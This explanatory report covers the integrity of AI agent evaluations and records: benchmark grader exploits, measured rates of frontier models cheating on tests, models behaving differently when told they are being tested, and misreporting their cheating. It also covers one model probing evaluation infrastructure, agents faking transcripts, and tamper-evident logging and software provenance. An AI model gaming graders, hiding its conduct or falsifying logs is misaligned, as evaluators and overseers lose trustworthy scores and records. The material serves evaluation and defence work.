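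The experiment doesn't show that any agent wrote an entry for someone else to read. At least one of the GPT-6 Astra pair saved its half in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect of an agent keeping notes for itself. But the agents couldn't tell whether the store was shared, so the equal rates can't be used to infer their intent. The researchers also searched the reasoning logged in the original version. Of the 381 paired agents that read another's entry, 21 had mentioned some other party, and none of those was a GPT-6 Astra agent. This is only mild evidence against intent to write for others, because logged reasoning may leave things out.

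The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs with this instruction, but in only 1 of 50 without it. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and without the reminder almost none looked again after its partner had written. A careful developer might add such a reminder to prevent mistakes, but here it led agents that were supposed to be working alone to share information.

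The design made discovery easy, because the tasks named the missing values and every agent in a run was a copy of the same model. The broad pattern held in the second version, except that formatting errors ruined 49 of the 50 runs with GPT-5.4. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores where agents are not meant to share, and a log of who wrote each entry where they are. The experiment had no such log, so an agent could at best work out that it had not written a number itself, and could not find out who had.

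## What happens when an agent can change what its grader reads?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a program, called the grader, that decides whether an agent has completed each one. Developers advertise the scores, and customers use them to choose a model. Like the pump company's payment program, the grader is an automated counterparty, but it issues scores instead of payments. It reads files and outputs from the environment where the agent has just worked, and often no person reviews the run before the grader records a score. If the agent can change what the grader reads, the grader may have no way to distinguish a real test result from something the agent wrote.

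### How an agent gets its score

In a typical coding task, the benchmark starts a container, a closed-off workspace on a computer, and loads a project with a known bug into it. The agent reads the bug report, edits files and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs tests on the project and awards the point if they pass. Other benchmarks compare the agent's answer with a stored one, inspect the final state of a website or database, or ask a second language model to judge the result.

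*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting an agent's benchmark score. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

A benchmark can fail to meet these conditions without any tampering. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, include impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

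Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, without completing any task. The checklist also helped the developers of CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, reduce its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Two of the checklist's items, isolating agents from the correct answers and clearing everything left over from earlier tasks, are about access. Much of the rest is about ordinary benchmark quality, such as whether the tests cover enough cases.

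### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how high an agent could score on eight well-known AI benchmarks if it ignored the tasks and tried only to get points. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

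A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, presented BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. It guides a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent maps the benchmark, including the scoring code and every point where material under a test-taker's control reaches that code.
2. It looks for eight types of flaw that the researchers had collected from earlier incidents, with some help from conventional code scanners.
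3. It builds a working exploit and runs the benchmark to see how many points the exploit gets.

Confirming that a suspected flaw matters is hard, so the third stage checks the auditor's claims with a score, which is easy to read. The exploit also had to start the benchmark in the official way, use a minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

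BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study, which together contain about 8,600 tasks. Nine of the exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all. OSWorld was among the nine, so the auditors' 73% on it in April probably reflected the limits of their first attempt more than any strength in the benchmark.

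The tool reported 219 separate flaws. The last column counts the benchmarks in which each type of flaw was a main reason the exploit worked. Four benchmarks had two such flaws.

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | 4 of 10 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 of 10 |
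| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs material that the agent controls | 2 of 10 |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The judging model may take part of the agent's answer as an instruction | 0 of 10 |
| Weak text matching | A wrong answer can still count as a match | 1 of 10 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader gives points without checking what the task was about | 1 of 10 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have influenced | 4 of 10 |
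| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 of 10 |

The two most common main flaws are failures of provenance. The grader reads that the tests passed but doesn't verify that the test program, not the agent, produced that result. Leaked answers are a different problem because every record the grader reads may be genuine, and the agent did submit the right answer. Signing the results would not help, so the benchmark has to control what the agent can read.

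The total of 219 flaws matters less than it seems. Most of them affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score unreliable. Some of the others may not be exploitable on their own.

BenchJack could also study the benchmark's code beforehand and had instructions to find a way around it, advantages that a model taking the test normally lacks. Its scores are therefore evidence of what is possible, but not of how often models do such things unasked.

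### What models did without being asked

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre, looked for cheating in the logs of tests it had already run. It used an AI tool to search the logs, and people then confirmed each successful case. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into solution contamination, where a model obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task intended. Neither term implies that the model meant to deceive anyone. CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

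Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in public software, CAISI had logs of five models attempting 498 tasks each. It found seven successes due to cheating in nearly 2,500 runs, or about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the code in two of them, and o4-mini passed the tests in the other five with changes that would not have fixed the bug. BenchJack's exploit, by contrast, earned a nearly perfect score on the same benchmark.

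The rate was also 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions online. It was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. That benchmark requires an agent to use a particular known weakness to produce a certain effect on a server, but several models produced the effect another way. They often found the same loophole in the same task, which suggests that a few badly designed tasks accounted for much of the rate.

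Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in the Cybench logs tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models sometimes edited the tests, but this had no effect because the grader restores the tests before scoring. Successful cheating was therefore rare partly because the defences worked. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases, and they come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

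Newer models also make such attempts. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to examine five 2026 models on hacking tasks, none of which had instructions to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
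|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These numbers aren't comparable with CAISI's success rates because they include failed attempts, and because AISI's definition covers any action outside the task's scope, such as attacking the wrong system. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. In the most extreme attempt, on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

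AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to training. The first results for the current generation of models vary even more. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tracker also counts behavior other than tampering with graders. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

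A low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In November, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that it was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed with the same sentence (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

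The same author almost dismissed some of the cheating as grader errors because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but on closer inspection they did not match the code. AISI's models also gave unreliable accounts of their cheating. When asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating cases.

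### Separating the agent from the grader

Wang and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks can be repaired. A second coding agent fixed the flaws in each benchmark, and BenchJack then attacked the repaired version. The fixes stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

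The researchers continued with the four benchmarks on which the repairs had worked: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could not find another exploit on those two, but a different attacker might. The researchers chose these four for their better design, so there is no reason to expect the same results from the other six.

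Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether the agent is isolated from its grader. If the two run in the same process, patching the code can't separate them, so the developers have to redesign the benchmark. This seems right in general, but SWE-bench Pro doesn't fit it perfectly, because isolation failure was one of its main flaws and yet three rounds of patches removed most of the problem.

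The most important fix is to grade in a separate environment. After the agent finishes, the benchmark copies its work to one the agent has never had access to and runs the grader there. (Software build platforms need a similar separation between one build and the next.) In coding benchmarks, the grader has to run the agent's program to test it, which gives the agent's code a second chance to interfere. The part of the grader that decides the score must therefore be inaccessible to that code too.

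Keeping the answers out of an agent's reach means removing them from its environment and limiting its access to the internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are public. Under the new rules described in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre's coding tests run fully offline, while its hacking tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. Agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, so a test without it may underestimate what they can do in practice. The limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had obtained a benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data.

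The grader should treat everything the agent submits as untrusted. It should read the answer as data in a fixed format, reject anything that doesn't fit, and never run the answer as part of its own program. If the judge is a language model, the benchmark should clearly mark where the agent's text begins and ends. If the grader can compute a result itself, it doesn't need to accept one from the agent's environment.

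A simple way to test a benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero on every task. This would have exposed the problem with τ-bench immediately. If the correct response to a task is to change nothing, the benchmark must also require something an idle agent won't produce, such as an explanation of why the request is impossible. But a score of zero doesn't show that the grader is safe from tampering, because an idle agent never tries to tamper with it.

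Evaluators can also look for cheating afterwards. CAISI suggests adding tests that the agent can't see, which could catch code written only to pass the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways to detect cheating on programming problems and found that hidden tests added little, while language models that reviewed the agent's work were highly effective in clear cases. Clear rules make this review easier. CAISI had never told its agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online. When it stated its rules more precisely, its review tool raised fewer false alarms.

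### What a flaw means for a reported score

A flaw in a benchmark means that its scores could be false. The best evidence of whether a particular score is false is the record of the model's runs, which shows what the model did. The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes such records, so when users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, others could check how much this had affected the rankings.

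At least one published score was badly inflated in this way. Wang and colleagues report that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%. The model's real ability may be somewhat higher, since it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

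A score can also be wrong when the model has done nothing improper. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because the tests accepted faulty fixes. Buntz reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Tighter security around the grader would not have corrected these errors.

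Even when evaluators detect the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR measures a "50% time horizon", which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The same runs gave three very different results:

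| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for an estimate of this kind.

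METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. Those scores came from other graders, and were shared by OpenAI, whose model METR was testing.

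## How does a log reveal tampering, and what can it miss?

CAISI and AISI found cheating by reading the records of agents' runs, which works only if nobody has altered those records. In July 2026, some agents tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts these findings from METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's models had got out of their test environments and into Hugging Face's systems.

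How well a tamper-evident log reveals such changes depends largely on who else holds a copy of one short hash.

### A hash chain and its owner

Suppose the pump company keeps a log of every change to its order file. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The log has eight entries, and someone alters the bank account in entry 3. Entry 3's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 4. If the person updates entry 4 to match, that entry's hash changes too and no longer matches the value in entry 5, and so on to the end. To hide the change, the person has to recompute six hashes, those of entries 3 through 8.

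The log's owner can easily recompute the hashes, since a computer can do thousands in less than a second. The result is a valid chain with a different history. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this, because the owner has the key and can sign the new ones.

A log's owner can't hide a change to old entries from someone who holds an earlier checkpoint, a short signed statement of how many entries the log has and what its latest hash is. If a supplier kept Monday's checkpoint, the company that owns the log can't rewrite anything up to Monday without producing a hash that differs from the supplier's. It can still rewrite everything since Monday, so longer gaps between checkpoints leave more history open to change. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, accepts this limit for PunkGo, a logging system for agents on a person's own computer. The agents can't alter the log, but anyone with full control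 of the computer can rebuild all of it. Detecting that would require a copy of the log's hash stored elsewhere.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 is still in a log of a million entries, the supplier would have to recompute nearly a million hashes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, wanted an untrusted log to be able to prove two things efficiently: that a given entry is still there, and that today's log is consistent with the one an auditor saw earlier. They used a tree of hashes. The common version, called a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. For eight entries:

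- h1 to h8 are the hashes of the entries.
- h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
- root = H(h1234, h5678).

The checkpoint now contains the root. To prove to the supplier that entry 3 is in the log, the company sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. This is an inclusion proof, and the supplier checks it as follows:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
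2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the company had altered entry 3, it would need to find other hashes that still lead to the same root, which is computationally infeasible. The supplier doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. It needs 3 hashes for eight entries, 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

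A consistency proof connects two versions of the log, whereas an inclusion proof concerns only one. Suppose the supplier holds a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and its root was H(h1234, h56). The company sends h1234, h56 and h78. The supplier recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root, H(h1234, H(h56, h78)), from all three. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the company had altered entry 2 in the meantime, no single value of h1234 would fit both roots.

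### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, which links the bank's web address to a public key. Browsers accept certificates from many issuers, called certificate authorities, so one compromised authority can vouch for a fake copy of almost any site. In 2011 intruders used DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to do this. Three Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which the newsletter Educated Guesswork describes as the first transparency system and still the most widely deployed.

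Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is meant to let anyone notice suspect certificates and audit the logs. For example, a bank can search for certificates in its name that it never requested. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the log makes it much harder to do so secretly.

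Adding a certificate to the tree takes time, so the log immediately returns a signed promise to add it, and browsers check that promise instead of the tree. This let authorities adopt the system without slowing down, but Educated Guesswork considers the resulting security much weaker. Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service, lists 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, including six in which a log never added a certificate it had promised to add. Sixteen of the failures were fatal to the log. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* attributes only one to a security compromise, two to cosmic rays, and most to ordinary engineering problems such as fragile databases.

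In newer transparency logs, readers check the inclusion proof itself, as Valsorda explains. One example is Google's public log of hashes for packages in the Go programming language. If someone moved a version label to different code, as in the tj-actions attack, the new code would not match the logged hash.

### One log, two histories

In four of Ayer's 23 cases, a log signed two histories that could not both be true. Two of these cases happened together in November 2020, at logs run by the certificate company TrustAsia. Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that Ayer's monitor had received a signed checkpoint for 228,935 entries when one of the logs had about 454,600. The log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, and the checkpoint's root did not match the one the monitor had computed for those entries. Another observer found a correct checkpoint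 signed less than a second after the bad one.

TrustAsia traced the problem to a stress test. It had cloned its production system and then mistakenly connected a test machine to the original, so the production server signed the clone's history. Both signatures were valid. Chrome retired the affected logs even though nobody had intended to deceive.

An earlier case raised the question of whether that is too harsh. In February 2017, a log run by the company Venafi restored an outdated backup after an Amazon outage, and for about two minutes it served nine monitors a history that it then abandoned. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued for keeping the log if no certificates were missing. Ayer disagreed in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), because any monitor that encountered the bad signed checkpoint (STH) would raise an alarm from then on, and "once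 a log signs an STH it can't take it back". Ayer has the better argument, because the programs that check logs cannot tell an innocent contradiction from a dishonest one.

Outside monitors could see the contradictions in the Venafi and TrustAsia logs. A dishonest operator would show the false history only to its victim and the true one to everyone else, which is called a split view. Each reader's view of the log would then pass every check. For this reason, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the standard, tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party.

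Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When it receives a new one, it checks the consistency proof and signs the checkpoint only if the new history extends the old. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures a reader requires determines how many witnesses must break the rules for two conflicting histories to both pass. If the reader requires 10 signatures from 15 witnesses, at least five witnesses must sign both histories, because any two groups of 10 have at least five members in common. If the reader requires eight, one bad witness is enough. If the reader requires seven, the operator needs none, because it can show each history to a different group of honest witnesses.

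According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world run 15 small devices built to witness logs. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so the devices are not fully independent. Witnesses also don't check the contents of entries, so they would sign a checkpoint covering a false "delivered" as readily as a true one.

### Two designs for agents and their costs

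Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which policy checks and approvals followed, what ran and what changed. It groups these events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and writes a 32-byte hash to the blockchain. The hash covers that batch and all earlier ones, while the events themselves stay private.

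Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch. Either delay is small next to a typical tool call. The blockchain fees depend on the batch size and the network. These are the projected fees for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

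| Events per batch | Time during which events can still change | Ethereum's main network | Cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, missing the one to the final event, which has no successor. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. But the researchers left the later hashes unchanged after each edit, whereas an owner altering the log would recompute them to produce a second valid history. The system detected such a history only when it used the blockchain.

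Notarized Agents moves the job of writing the record to the service that receives an agent's call. The service signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. If the pump company's bank did this, the payment program could not forge or alter the receipt for a transfer.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, reports median times of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, with a receipt size of 467 bytes. The tests used a simulated log on the same laptop, so they exclude network delays, though a service could avoid waiting on the network by publishing receipts in the background. Speed and receipt size are unlikely to hold the design back. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts yet. A service could also collude with the agent's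 operator, and a log could withhold receipts, for example by returning ten matches when it holds twenty.

### Blockchain or witnesses?

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. Everyone sees the same blockchain, and the hashes survive if the operator goes out of business. The parties still have to agree on which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or an operator could use two accounts and show each party a different one. Somebody also has to preserve the events, since a hash can't restore them.

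Using witnesses incurs no blockchain fee per checkpoint, and witnesses check consistency before signing. Finding enough independent witnesses is difficult. Google's production witness is listed as in preparation on transparency.dev, and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists its own as under construction, although IPng has tested a trial version with 50,000 logs.

A blockchain seems unnecessary for the pump company and its supplier, since they already do business and could exchange checkpoints directly or choose witnesses together. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense when the agents of two strangers deal with each other only once.

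### Events that never reached the log

Both methods protect entries only after somebody has written them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the writer is unreliable. An agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false records. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence that the model had never produced.

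The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded the traffic to and from the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own account exposed all 28 falsehoods, though the test was easy because the researchers knew what was false. The hash chain's score was certain in advance, because the harness computed the hashes over whatever it had written.

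In harder tests on 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed beforehand, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In another set, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exemptions. An AI model that knew the rules failed in all 65 attempts to get newly written text past the comparison, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence. A stricter rule then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

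Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking a log. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals, while panels of three people recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had gaps, and the records showed no sign of them.

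Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites the 28 runs in arguing more generally that a log can be intact but incomplete. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four.

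Two different versions of that month could produce the same log, including every hash, signature and checkpoint. In one, the agent sent three approved emails. In the other, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. Any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so it can't establish that the claim is true. A single genuine email with no recorded approval would disprove the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

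Zhao's proof assumes that the agent's side omits events but never invents them, so it covers only half of the 28 runs. Inventions are the simpler case, since a hash is equally valid for a true sentence and a false one. (The valid build attestations on TanStack's malicious packages had a similar limit.)

Designers of agent logs generally acknowledge that their logs can be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) measured the completeness of another system's records. That system captured every expected model and tool call but scored only 0.652 across all the kinds of evidence the test scenarios called for.

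A second record helps most if it is kept at a point every relevant action has to go through. The pump company's payments all go through its bank, so the bank statement would reveal a transfer missing from the payment program's log, but it would not show whether any pumps had arrived.

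## What does signed provenance prove?

A transparency log can show that nobody has changed the record of a software release, but not how the release was made. For that, developers use signed provenance, an attestation (a signed statement about a piece of software) that links a package to the source code and the build that produced it. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations, so they are a good test of what an attestation proves.

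### From source code to installer

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared the publishing records of five package registries. One example there is undici, a JavaScript package for making web requests. A new version of such a package reaches its users in these steps:

1. A developer merges a change into the project's repository on GitHub. The developer doesn't have to sign the new snapshot of the code.
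2. The release workflow starts on one of GitHub's machines. GitHub signs a short-lived token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. The workflow creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Sigstore checks the token and signs a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate soon expires.
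4. The workflow writes a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording how a piece of software came to exist. The statement gives the package's name and hash, followed by a claim about it: which platform built it, from which repository and snapshot, and with which settings. The workflow signs the statement with its new private key.
5. The workflow uploads the package and the attestation. If the package's owner has registered this workflow as a "trusted publisher", npm accepts the upload and signs the release with its own key.
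6. A user's installer downloads the package. The user can then verify the attestation, or not bother.

GitHub's signed token already contains the identity, but the token is a credential, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out that PyPI can't share it with users. Sigstore's certificate puts the same identity in a form that anyone may see. Maintainers also have no signing keys to look after, as Sigstore notes, so a thief can't get one by stealing a maintainer's laptop. However, any code that obtains the token while the workflow is running can get a certificate too.

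PyPI's process is much the same. According to PyPI, each file can have two attestations, one showing which workflow published it and a more general one about its source.

### What a consumer's check compares

SLSA's *Build* guidance divides verification into two main parts. In the first, the checking program verifies the signature, confirms that the hash in the statement matches the package, and looks up the builder in its own list of trusted builders. In the second, it compares the statement with what it expects for a package of that name. It should compare at least the builder, the source repository, the build type, and any settings that someone outside the build platform could choose.

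Anyone can build a malicious package from their own repository and get a valid attestation for it, so the program has to know which repository is the right one. It can remember the first version it saw and report any change, or the package's producer can declare the right values. In Go, a package's name is the location of its repository, so the program can identify the right repository from the name.

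Honest provenance can also be slightly wrong. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found release workflows that edit the source code, save the result as a new snapshot and then publish it. The provenance records the snapshot that started the workflow instead of the edited one in the package.

The malicious TanStack releases would have passed both parts of the check. According to SLSA, their attestations named GitHub's hosted machines, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch, just as a legitimate release's would. The attacker's code had entered that workflow through the poisoned cache and used the workflow's token to obtain the attestations. The attestations were true, because the packages did come from that workflow, but they didn't cover whether the workflow had run the code its owners intended.

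### Level 2 or Level 3?

SLSA grades builds on four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong snapshot, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

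On the day of the attack, Kurmi reported that the TanStack packages had valid Level 3 attestations and called this an extremely rare escalation. Other reports described them the same way. SLSA's own analysis agrees that the attestations were valid but puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 3 requires isolation, and the attack broke three of the isolation rules:

- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
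- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to persist into a later build or influence its environment.

The first and third rules failed together when the release workflow unpacked the folder that the size workflow had saved. The second rule failed when the attacker took a token instead of a key. SLSA is right to count the token under that rule, because a Sigstore user needs the token to get a new key accepted.

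SLSA has the better argument, though it has an interest in showing that its highest level didn't fail. The reports were wrong about the platform, though right about the signatures. The isolation rules had been in SLSA's standard since 2023. A signature also can't establish a level by itself, because the checking program assigns the level from its own list of trusted builders. SLSA gives the example of a builder that claims Level 3 but is trusted only up to Level 2.

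SLSA says that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning, which follows from the first rule. The size workflow would still have run an outsider's code, because the standard doesn't cover whether a workflow's trigger is safe. Level 3 also doesn't protect users from a project whose own source code is malicious. SLSA's guarantee is only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

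### Useful evidence or false reassurance?

TanStack can be read as evidence that provenance still works as intended, by keeping out impostors and helping investigators trace an attack. It can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that provenance gives false reassurance when an attacker controls the pipeline itself.

The claim about impostors is correct if the check compares repositories. Someone who uploads a fake package under the name of a company's internal one can't produce an attestation from the company's repository, so the package fails the check. The check doesn't help a user who mistypes a name and installs a lookalike, because the lookalike can have valid provenance from its own repository.

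Provenance can also expose an attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials and uploads a package directly. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript package, to publish two malicious versions. Neither had the provenance evidence that earlier releases carried. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* similarly argues that if a hacked Python project had used attestations, people whose lock files recorded them would have noticed something odd. LiteLLM adopted attestations only after its attack, so its users had nothing to compare at the time.

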